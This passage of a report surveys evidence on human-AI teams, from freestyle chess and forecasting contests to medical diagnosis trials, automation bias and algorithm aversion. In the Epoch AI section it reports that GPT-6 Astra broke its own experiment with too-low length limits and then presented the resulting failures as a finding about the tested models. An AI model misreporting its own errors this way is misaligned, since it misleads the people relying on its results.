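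Collins expects the same trouble in jobs where people do know things the machine doesn't. Meehl's broken leg justified an override because it was rare and obvious, but Collins argues that people who are free to intervene see "broken legs everywhere". He cites an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people mostly declined to use an algorithm that they had already seen outperform them, and lost money as a result. In studies of this kind, he writes, the algorithm usually improves people's performance but would do even better without them, which makes the result augmentation without synergy.

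He accepts that good human partners exist. He says the best freestyle players overruled their engines only a few times a game, and had probably spent hundreds or thousands of hours on chess. He doubts that employers in other fields could train many people to that level.

An employer might not have to, if it could find the good partners it already has. Suppose a hospital group employs 100 radiologists and has an AI that reads 85 of every 100 scans correctly. Ten of the radiologists would raise that score to 88 by working with the AI, and the other 90 would lower it to 83:

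| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI alone everywhere | 85 |
| Every radiologist works with the AI | 83.5 |
| Only the ten good partners work with the AI, which reads the other scans alone | 85.3 |

Selection turns a loss into a gain and requires only a record of how each person's overrides turned out. This is the best reply to Collins, but much of Collins's argument still holds, because the AI still reads nine-tenths of the scans alone and the overall gain is a third of a point.

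### Who does well in a team

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested whether choosing the best chess players would have been a good way to pick partners for chess engines. They gathered the records of all the official team and engine tournaments they could identify up to 2017, identified the players behind the aliases, and kept those who belonged to FIDE, the international chess federation. Then they added the same players' ordinary tournament games since 2000. The sample had 112 players from 39 national federations, with an average rating a little above 1800.

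In the engine events, the program chose every move during the game, but a person had selected the engine, tuned its settings and prepared its database. The main estimates were:

| | Ordinary chess | Team events | Engine events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games analyzed | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Effect of 183 more points of chess rating | Chance of winning up 22 points, of losing down 16 | None on winning, slightly fewer losses | None detectable |
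| Effect of a better record in the same format (one standard deviation) | | Chance of winning up 7.6 points | Chance of losing down about 8 points |

Chess rating strongly predicted results in ordinary games but barely predicted them in games involving engines. The engine's rating didn't predict results either, probably because strong engines were free or cost about $60, so everyone had one. Players who had done well in a machine format tended to do well in it again. Using past results to predict later ones is slightly circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also counted how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer team games.

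The researchers describe skill with machines as unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. The evidence for a negative relationship is weak, because it comes only from an analysis of 84 games in the engine events and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). That analysis also compares each player's results over time. It suggests that people who improved at chess didn't improve with machines, but it doesn't show that strong players make poor partners. In the team games, which do provide evidence about stronger and weaker players, a higher rating made no difference to the chance of winning.

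Part of this could be due to who entered. A grandmaster might try a team event out of curiosity or for the prize money, but a weak player with no gift for engines has little reason to. The weak players who do enter would then be unusually good with engines, and chess skill would look less useful than it is. Krakowski and colleagues checked that players in the first team events had much the same ratings as those in ordinary events that year (2,462 and 2,487 on average). But everyone in the sample had entered a machine event at some point, so the check can't rule out this selection effect.

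The winners' backgrounds fit the main finding, at least. The researchers traced 12 of the 20 people who had won team or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, the level of a strong club player.

Collins, like Cowen, thinks chess skill stopped mattering because overconfident grandmasters interfere too often. Krakowski and colleagues think the engine already supplies the chess skill, so more skill from the player adds nothing. Their data provide some evidence for the second explanation. Compared with ordinary chess, team games had 84% fewer clear errors but also 58% fewer outstanding moves, as if the engines had made everybody play alike. The difference matters to an employer because an overconfident expert could improve by learning restraint, which wouldn't help an expert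 whose knowledge the machine has made redundant. Settling the question would require a record of what each engine recommended before the player moved, which the study didn't have.

The result is a poor guide to hiring in fields where the AI does only part of the job. The researchers give the example of perfumers, whose old skills are still valuable because software can do some of the work of composing a fragrance but can't smell the result or predict how it will make people feel. A hospital would be rash to conclude from chess that a programmer would work as well with its AI as its best radiologist would. The study also doesn't measure synergy, because the teams played other teams and the engines played other engines.

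### How the human contribution shrinks

Tyler Cowen based his forecast about work partly on freestyle chess, but he never thought the teams' advantage was permanent. Collins summarizes the stages Cowen expected. At first the machine adds little to what a person can do. Later it is strong but still benefits from human help, then it needs only occasional guidance, and in the end people should leave it alone.

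Cowen thought the last stage might be close in 2013, when he wrote Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* He listed four ways in which a person could still improve on an engine:

- steering its search toward promising moves
- noticing where several programs disagreed and having them look again
- deciding when to spend more or less time on a move
- preparing an opening trap for a program whose habits were known

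He expected steering, timekeeping and traps to become less useful as engines improved. Spotting disagreements between programs would stay useful for longer, but people would have to look deeper to find serious ones and would find it harder to decide which program to believe. Earlier players could rely on rules such as "Fritz is better in the endgame", but near-perfect programs have no such obvious weaknesses.

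All of this also takes time. Some participants in a forum discussion that Cowen followed thought people no longer improved on the computer's play at 90 minutes a game but still did at a day per move. Their judgment about 90-minute games may have been slightly early, since teams were still a little ahead of computers alone at about that speed in 2014.

Cowen applied the chess result to jobs. Someone might train to help a program read medical scans and add real value for thirteen years, though finding an improvement takes longer each year. Then the contribution suddenly disappears, and the person becomes what economists call a zero-marginal-product worker, who adds nothing to output. Cowen allowed that such a worker could even reduce output.

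This can happen to someone whose skill hasn't changed at all. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. If the AI is the better of the two, then:

synergy = e × c − (1 − e) × f

Take a radiologist who corrects 20% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers:

| AI's errors per 100 scans | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Synergy |
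|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.0 | 1.7 | +1.3 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.6 |

As the AI improves, there are fewer errors for the radiologist to find and more right answers that the radiologist might wrongly change. The remaining errors will probably also be harder to spot, so the turning point could come sooner than the table suggests. The radiologist can delay it by overriding the AI less readily. If the radiologist wrongly changed only 0.2% of the right answers, the team would outperform the AI alone until the AI's error rate fell to about 1%.

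The essayist Gwern Branwen takes a harsher view. He estimates that human-AI teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in the board game Go. He argues that engines were always going to keep improving, so writers who presented these teams as a lasting model for work encouraged complacency about unemployment. His figure for chess is about right if the period began with the 2005 tournament, since the best teams and engines were hard to tell apart by 2017.

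Some people in chess dispute that the era is over. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes research into openings as joint work by a person and an engine, though it also promotes the company's database of correspondence games. Nearly every correspondence game is now drawn, so the results can't show who is right.

A better reply to Branwen is that a short phase can still be worth using. A hospital deciding how to read scans next year loses nothing if its human-AI team becomes obsolete in five years, as long as it keeps measuring the team's results and is willing to stop using it. A student choosing a thirty-year career has much more reason to worry. Branwen's argument is stronger as a warning about careers than as advice about organizing work today.

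### Combining engines without a person

Cowen returned to the subject after DeepMind published more results from AlphaZero. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?*, he called cooperation "a loser right now" but thought it might come back once there were several programs as good as AlphaZero. The programs would sometimes disagree, and a person could question them further to find a better move. He took this as a sign that automation may eliminate a job only temporarily.

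In the same post, Cowen redescribed what the human partner had been doing all along. He wrote that the person's role was to settle disagreements between programs, either by siding with one or by giving some moves more engine time, rather than to replace the machine's judgment with human judgment.

If he is right, the chess result supports human-AI teams less than it seemed to. A team that ran three engines and beat a single engine may have shown mainly that three engines are better than one, and software can also do the work of comparing them. Cowen himself reported that a program had taken over that comparison in chess by 2024. To isolate the person's contribution, a tournament would have to give the computer-only entrants the same engines and a simple rule for combining them.

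Forecasting contests have tried something close to that rule. Metaculus, a platform where people and programs estimate the chances of future events, pools its AI bots' forecasts by formula, so nobody has to settle their disagreements. For yes-or-no questions, it uses the median of the bots' probabilities. In spring 2026 the best bot scored −4.51 against a team of professional forecasters, where zero means equal performance. Pools of two to ten bots scored around −2, although the differences were small enough to be noise.

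Pooling fails when the pool includes too many weak members. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a pool of the ten best bots scored −0.26 the following season, while a pool of all 274 scored −12.08. A person or a rule has to choose the members. Metaculus used a rule, picking its top ten by their scores on a separate set of questions.

Cowen could answer that a median only combines finished forecasts, while a person can ask each program why it disagrees and have it look again. That would help in open-ended work, but another AI could do it too, so the person would have to do it better.

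### How far work resembles chess

Defenders of teamwork often object to Branwen that a short phase in chess needn't mean a short phase in an office, because chess has fixed rules, a board both players can see in full, and a result nobody disputes. He replies that if chess is too unlike other work to show that teams will fade, it also can't show that they will flourish, as Cowen and Kasparov argued when the chess results favored teams.

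Kasparov sees nothing special about chess as a metaphor for other activities or as a test of intelligence, according to *Grandmasters vs. Gigabytes* (Hanson, 2017), a review of his book *Deep Thinking*. He thinks early computer scientists made a big mistake in expecting a chess machine to unlock the secrets of human thought. Yet in the same book he retells the story of the 2005 tournament and calls the combination of human strategy and computer tactics "overwhelming". These two positions are compatible only if the lesson about teams applies mostly to chess.

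Hanson criticizes Kasparov for a different kind of generalization, from what computers can't do now to what they will never do. Kasparov wrote that computers don't understand general concepts, and Hanson answered that they might tomorrow. Nine years of progress since then suggest his caution was wise. Kasparov also described a pattern in contests between people and machines: thousands of years of human dominance, a few decades of weak competition, a few years of real struggle, and then "game over". In chess, human-computer teams had their best years just after that struggle ended.

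Some differences between chess and other work favor human partners. In chess, the person and the engine see the same board, but in other work the person may know a relevant fact that the AI doesn't, as with Professor Glotz's broken leg. For example, a doctor may learn in conversation that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, which no scan will reveal. The person loses that advantage once someone enters the fact in the record the AI reads, but in many jobs nobody does.

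Goals also tend to be less clear outside chess. As Krakowski and colleagues point out, businesses have conflicting aims, people negotiate over the rules or break them, and past data become a poor guide when conditions change. A person has to decide what the AI should try to achieve. But a manager can often do that in advance and then let the AI do the work, so unclear goals alone are not a reason to make every decision jointly.

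Other differences suggest that a human partner would add less in other work than in chess. Freestyle players could test an override on an analysis board before playing it, but a doctor can't undo a treatment and try another. Some of freestyle players' contribution was also preparation against a particular opponent's openings, which has no counterpart in reading scans.

Chess's fixed rules also helped the machines. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI and the ‘Augmentation’ Fallacy* points out that AlphaZero started with only the rules, taught itself chess in four hours and then beat the best existing engine. The article warns executives not to assume that AI will always be an assistant, because companies are building virtual factories in which machines could learn the same way. Its example is Siemens, which uses digital copies of sawmills to improve their output. The argument is persuasive for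 sawmills, which engineers can simulate well, but much less so for patients or markets, where a system trained on an inaccurate simulation would learn the wrong lessons.

Jobs differ in how many facts are hidden, how easily decisions can be checked and how clear the goals are, so chess is neither a best case nor a worst case for teams in general. The only way to find out how a team will do at a particular job is to test one.

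### The case for leaving the AI alone

When an AI is more accurate than a person, and the person can't pick out its mistakes, adding the person takes up time and makes the results worse. The AI then works better alone, even if it isn't perfect. Collins thinks some fields have already reached that point.

Even a team with synergy may not be worth having. Suppose the AI reads 85 of 100 scans correctly and the team reads 86, but the radiologist has to spend five minutes on each scan. The hospital pays for more than eight hours of a specialist's time to get one more correct reading. If the radiologist could do more good in that time by talking to patients or performing biopsies, the AI should read the scans alone, even though the team is more accurate.

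Deferring to the machine most of the time, as Cowen advised, protects a team's accuracy but doesn't reduce its cost. A team whose human partner always defers will produce the same results as the AI alone, but costs more.

One objection is that nobody would notice if the AI got worse. Hospitals buy new scanners and patient populations change, so an error rate measured last year may no longer be accurate. This is a good reason to keep checking the AI, but a radiologist could do that by reading one scan in twenty independently and comparing the answers, without working as a team with the AI or having the power to override it on the rest.

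Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that the argument assumes the AI is better at the job as a whole, when employers often know only that it is better at a test. How much AI can do without people in 2026 depends a great deal on the kind of work.

### Forecasters and bots

Forecasting is one of the areas where AI alone has come closest to the best people. In each season of its contest, Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots' scores against the professionals have been:

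| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4. By summer the remaining gap was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). The best individual scores still came from professionals. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in spring, and Wilson reports that four did so in summer.

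The "teams" here were ten professionals and ten bots. Members forecast individually, analysts combined each team's forecasts by formula, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. No team contained both people and AI, so the contest doesn't measure augmentation or synergy. It does show that a pool of bots can perform about as well as a pool of experts, which is a much higher standard than the typical employee.

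People influenced the bots' forecasts too, but before the forecasting began instead of during it. The bots' makers chose the models, the news sources and the way of combining repeated runs, much as people tuned the programs in engine chess. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which share a standard prompt, and in spring, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten. So the makers' design work seems to have helped, though some makers may just have spent more on computing.

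Equal accuracy doesn't make a mixed team pointless. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose two events both happen. The professionals had given one of them 80% and the other 50%, and the bots had given the reverse. Measured as 100 × ln(probability), each side's average is:

(100 × ln 0.80 + 100 × ln 0.50) / 2 ≈ −45.8

Averaging the two forecasts would have given both events 65%, for a score of 100 × ln 0.65 ≈ −43.1, which is 2.7 points better than either side alone. On yes-or-no questions, averaging always beats both sides when their scores are equal and their forecasts aren't identical, and the gain grows with the size of their disagreements. The professionals and bots clearly disagreed. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger.

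Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for this kind of combination. The company sells forecasts by people with outstanding records, whom it calls Superforecasters, and says the answer is "Superforecasters plus AI". It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic gives the conclusion some support. The arithmetic also doesn't require collaboration, because the people and the bots could work in isolation and a spreadsheet could combine their forecasts.

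### Grading AI on a research group's own work

AI working alone does less well on open-ended office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

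The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have caught the mistake, which suggests that people can still contribute to this work.

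*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, so a person still has to check and repair the output.

These tests compared the AI alone with the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and didn't measure a team. The scores therefore don't show whether an employee who fixes a model's draft would finish sooner than one who starts from nothing, or would spend so long finding errors that the draft saves no time.

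Epoch's experience also shows how the third position, that AI should work alone, can become right one task at a time. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach the required standard. On that account, side-by-side work is a stage before automation, and AI may be ready to work alone on charts but not yet on experiments.

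### A trial that did measure teams

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people and AI worked together. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which gave an existing AI model extra training, known as fine-tuning.

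Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a stronger AI makes a faster team, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on the person. Fable 5 may have made better use of the participants' ideas, or it may have needed fewer of them. The first explanation would suggest that a human partner will be worth keeping for longer than the second would. Telling them apart requires a run in which the AI attempts the same task alone.

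## When a person and an AI judge the same case

METR's pilot did not test the AI alone, but many experiments on joint judgment do. In most of them, a person and an AI assess the same case and the person makes the final decision. These experiments test how well the person can tell when the AI is wrong, an ability that integrated teams depend on heavily.

### What an override is worth

A person who accepts every answer the AI gives will score exactly what the AI scores. The team's result can differ only on overrides, so the formula has the same form as the one for routing:

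change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Suppose a person and an AI forecast the exam marks of 100 students. A forecast counts as right if it falls within five marks, so both can be right about the same student. The person overrides the AI on 10 students and is right about four of them. If the AI was right about seven of those ten, the overrides lower the team's accuracy by 3 percentage points. If the AI was right about only three, they raise it by 1 point. The person did equally well in both cases, so the results differ only because of the AI's accuracy on the students the person chose to override.

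The rule that more than half of the overrides must be right applies only to yes-or-no questions. A diagnosis has many possible answers, so the doctor and the AI can both be wrong even when they disagree. A doctor who is right in 40% of overrides still helps if the AI was right in fewer than 40% of those cases.

In both the hotel-review and bird experiments covered by Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI made 27 errors in every 100 cases. People corrected at least 17 of those errors in the bird experiment, but for every 100 hotel reviews, they replaced four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones.

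### The average across experiments

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the usual starting point for this debate. It combined 370 comparisons, measuring each difference in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
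| Synergy, creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy, subtasks fixed in advance | +0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 6.4 points higher than the person alone and 2.3 points lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

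Teams did significantly better at creating than at deciding, but the evidence for synergy in creative work is weak because the confidence interval includes zero. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that making a picture or a document combines work that needs insight with routine work, so the person and the AI can each do the part they do best. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person had to make the final choice.

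The largest contrast is between teams where the person was stronger and teams where the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at knowing when to trust it. There may also be a simpler reason, since the person almost always had the final say. A person who is better than the AI starts from the better answer and only needs to take some good advice, while a weaker person has to abandon their own answer in most disagreements just to match the AI.

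Only three experiments fixed a division of subtasks in advance, and they produced just four comparisons. The average effect was positive but far too imprecise to support a conclusion. Researchers had studied showing the AI's confidence and having it explain its answers much more, but neither made a significant difference to synergy.

*Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on supervising AI, notes that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022–23, though they show no gain either. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that this was not the start of an improvement. It covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis, yet it again found augmentation without synergy.

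In the update, teams with some division of labor had higher augmentation and synergy than other teams. Explanations from the AI were also associated with higher augmentation this time. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both results as ideas to test in future experiments, since studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Whether people can learn when to trust the AI

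Some of the loss may come from how researchers design their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, had no practice, and never found out which answers were right. People can't learn where an AI tends to fail under those conditions. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition that gave participants the correct answers as they went along.

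Average synergy was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with synergy of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so people may need to see some results before they know which explanations to believe.

The evidence is tentative because only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Many jobs also provide poor feedback. A radiologist may learn months later whether a shadow was a tumor, or may never learn.

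People may also differ in how well they work with an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) separates the skill of solving problems alone from the skill of solving them with an AI, and finds that both matter and are only moderately correlated. The best solo performers usually still did best with an AI, whereas chess rating made almost no difference to results in freestyle events. The paper uses "synergy" to mean the gain over the person alone, which this report calls augmentation.

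The paper contrasts these back-and-forth collaborations with those in a second data set, where people only received advice. Those teams gained nothing on the items the AI got wrong. Conversation may help because a person can question part of an answer instead of having to accept or reject all of it, but comparing two separate data sets can't establish that.

### Doctors with language models

Diagnosis offers some of the clearest tests, because researchers can give the same written cases to doctors, to an AI, and to doctors using the AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, or with the reference sources alone. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases adapted from real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for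 and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing who had written it.

On its own, GPT-4 scored far higher than the doctors, but it hardly helped them when they used it. Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as one reason. They had refined the prompt for the AI-alone runs beforehand, while the doctors had to write their own. The AI-alone score therefore includes some human skill, applied once in advance rather than case by case.

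Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve how doctors and the AI worked together in a follow-up trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, first released in 2025. They gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to collaborate. In the AI-first group, doctors could use the AI's assessment from the start. In the AI-second group, they answered unaided, entered the case and their answer, and could revise after reading the AI's response. The AI also compared its assessment with the doctor's, pointed out where they differed and criticized each diagnosis.

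| Trial and workflow | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% |

The abstract of the second trial gives the AI-alone score as 90%, close to the AI's median of 89.5%. On either figure, the doctors did much better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. The gap between the teams and the AI wasn't statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so a real loss of several points would have been easy to miss.

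Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the first trial to the collaborative design. This is plausible because both trials used the same cases and scoring, and the doctors' unaided scores were almost identical. But the second trial took place a year later, and its doctors had more experience with AI. A fairer test would randomly assign doctors to the ordinary or the collaborative version.

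The order of the two opinions made no clear difference to the total score. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher, but the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. This counts somewhat against the view that doctors should always commit to an answer first so that the AI can't sway them, since being swayed will usually help if the AI is the better diagnostician.

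Another possible reason is that the doctors swayed the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. When the doctor went first, the AI was given the doctor's answer and told to ignore it while forming its own. A second opinion obtained this way can repeat the doctor's mistake, so the AI should assess the case before anyone gives it the doctor's view.

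The AI-second doctors used the advice fairly well. After they read it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They still left some of the AI's better answers unused.

Other medical results vary with the task and the doctor. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an AI's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased answers greatly reduced the benefit.

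*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of cancer imaging. Clinicians detected 66% of cancers alone and 79% with AI, and they correctly cleared 82% of healthy cases alone and 87% with AI. The overall improvement wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is again with clinicians alone, so it measures augmentation.

### Too much trust and too little

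A person can make a mistake by following the AI when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Researchers often call these errors overreliance and underreliance.

Training doesn't remove the first error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

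Doctors who received the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each affected case. Real advice would probably contain fewer serious errors, so the trial is better evidence of how easily an error misleads a doctor than of how often this happens in practice. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

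*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known evidence of the opposite error. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people and a statistical model used the same information from students' applications to forecast how successful the students had been on a business degree. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts.

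Before the main task, some participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, some saw how their own turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. All of them then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among people who hadn't seen its results. Seeing their own errors barely changed participants' confidence in themselves.

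Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost participants money. The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and their own $1.38. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The same thing happened in a task about airline traffic, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

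The study is narrower than many people think. Logg (2019) points out that others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, though it is about what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake. Participants also made one choice for the whole set of forecasts, so they weren't overriding particular answers.

In Dietvorst's experiments, feedback made participants less willing to use the model, even though it was the better forecaster. This casts doubt on the hope that feedback will teach people when to trust an AI. But participants saw only ten or fifteen forecasts, which gave them little chance to learn which kinds of case the model handled badly. They also had to use the model for every case or none, so they couldn't have applied that knowledge even if they had gained it. Feedback seems likely to help only where the AI's failures follow a pattern and the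 person can decide case by case whether to rely on it.

A general warning to trust the AI less, or more, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor overrides five of its 20 wrong answers and five of its 80 right ones. The team also scores 80. After a lecture on the dangers of AI, the doctor overrides 10 of the wrong answers but also 20 of the right ones. Overreliance has fallen, but so has the team's score, to 70. The doctor needed to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the lecture only made the doctor more suspicious of both.

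*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Small adjustments can do only limited damage, so allowing them is a reasonable compromise where staff would otherwise ignore the AI. This approach works better for numbers than for diagnoses, which can't be adjusted by small amounts.

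### Several people and one AI

A group might notice an error that one person misses. Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested this in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* with 46 master's students and 19 logic puzzles. Twenty-two students worked individually with an AI, and the rest formed groups of four. The AI was a mock-up with scripted answers, 13 correct and six wrong. The first nine were correct, to build trust before the errors began.

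Every student first answered alone. Some groups then discussed the puzzle before they saw the AI's answer, and others saw the answer before they began talking:

| Who gave the final answer | Right | Difference from the AI's 68.4% |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the AI | 69.1% | +0.7 |
| Group that talked before seeing the AI's answer | 75.0% | +6.6 |
| Group that saw the AI's answer before talking | 78.9% | +10.5 |

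None of the differences from the AI was statistically significant. There were too few groups (the paper reports six, although its test statistics imply seven). The pattern does fit the idea that groups are harder to mislead, since they were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. Groups that talked first resisted bad advice best, but they also rejected more good advice, perhaps because they had already settled on an answer and had only a minute to reconsider.

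The researchers conclude that discussion with peers is the most powerful aid to performance, but their error counts make that less certain. The groups that talked first gave 76 answers in total. Combining the members' individual answers would have produced 38 errors. The groups made 32 errors after discussion and 19 after receiving the AI's advice. The AI alone would have made 24. Most of the improvement came after the AI's advice arrived, though the members were still talking to one another then. Employers would also have to pay four people to answer each question.

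### Pooling separate diagnoses

The strongest evidence for having people and AI judge the same case comes from studies in which they never confer. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practice diagnosis. The data included 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors, and lists of five diagnoses from each of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

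A formula combined the lists. Each diagnosis earned one point for a first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of its source. As a simplified example with equal weights, three sources each give their top two:

| Source | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Pericarditis | Pulmonary embolism |
| First AI | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
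| Second AI | Asthma | Pulmonary embolism |

Pulmonary embolism gets 1.5 points and the others get 1 each, so it ranks highest even though nobody put it first. The method works because there are many ways to be wrong about a patient and few ways to be right, so judges agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones.

Adding a single doctor's list of diagnoses improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor. It also improved the combined results of all five models. The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it, usually in first place. When a doctor missed the correct diagnosis, a model had listed it at least as often.

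This bears on Tyler Cowen's suspicion that the human partner in freestyle chess mostly settled disagreements between programs. Here, adding a person to a set of programs still helped, because the models resembled one another. They agreed with each other more than they agreed with doctors, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. A sixth model would probably have repeated more of the existing errors than a doctor did.

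The gain could be smaller in a hospital. The platform chose its cases partly for their teaching value, so they may not resemble a normal day's patients, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they found as an upper bound. They combined the lists afterwards, so no doctor used a pooled list to treat anyone. Adding a doctor helped the best of the five models least, and today's models are better than all five.

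According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the collectives' advantage is greatest for complex, open-ended questions. The study included only open-ended cases, so it didn't test this. The claim is still plausible, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question can't differ.

Pooling can work on narrower questions too. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports that averaging an AI's probability with a senior clinician's confidence gave 98.1% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for the clinicians alone. The AI alone scored 97%, but that figure is an average over several data sets, so the small apparent gain over either alone may not be real.

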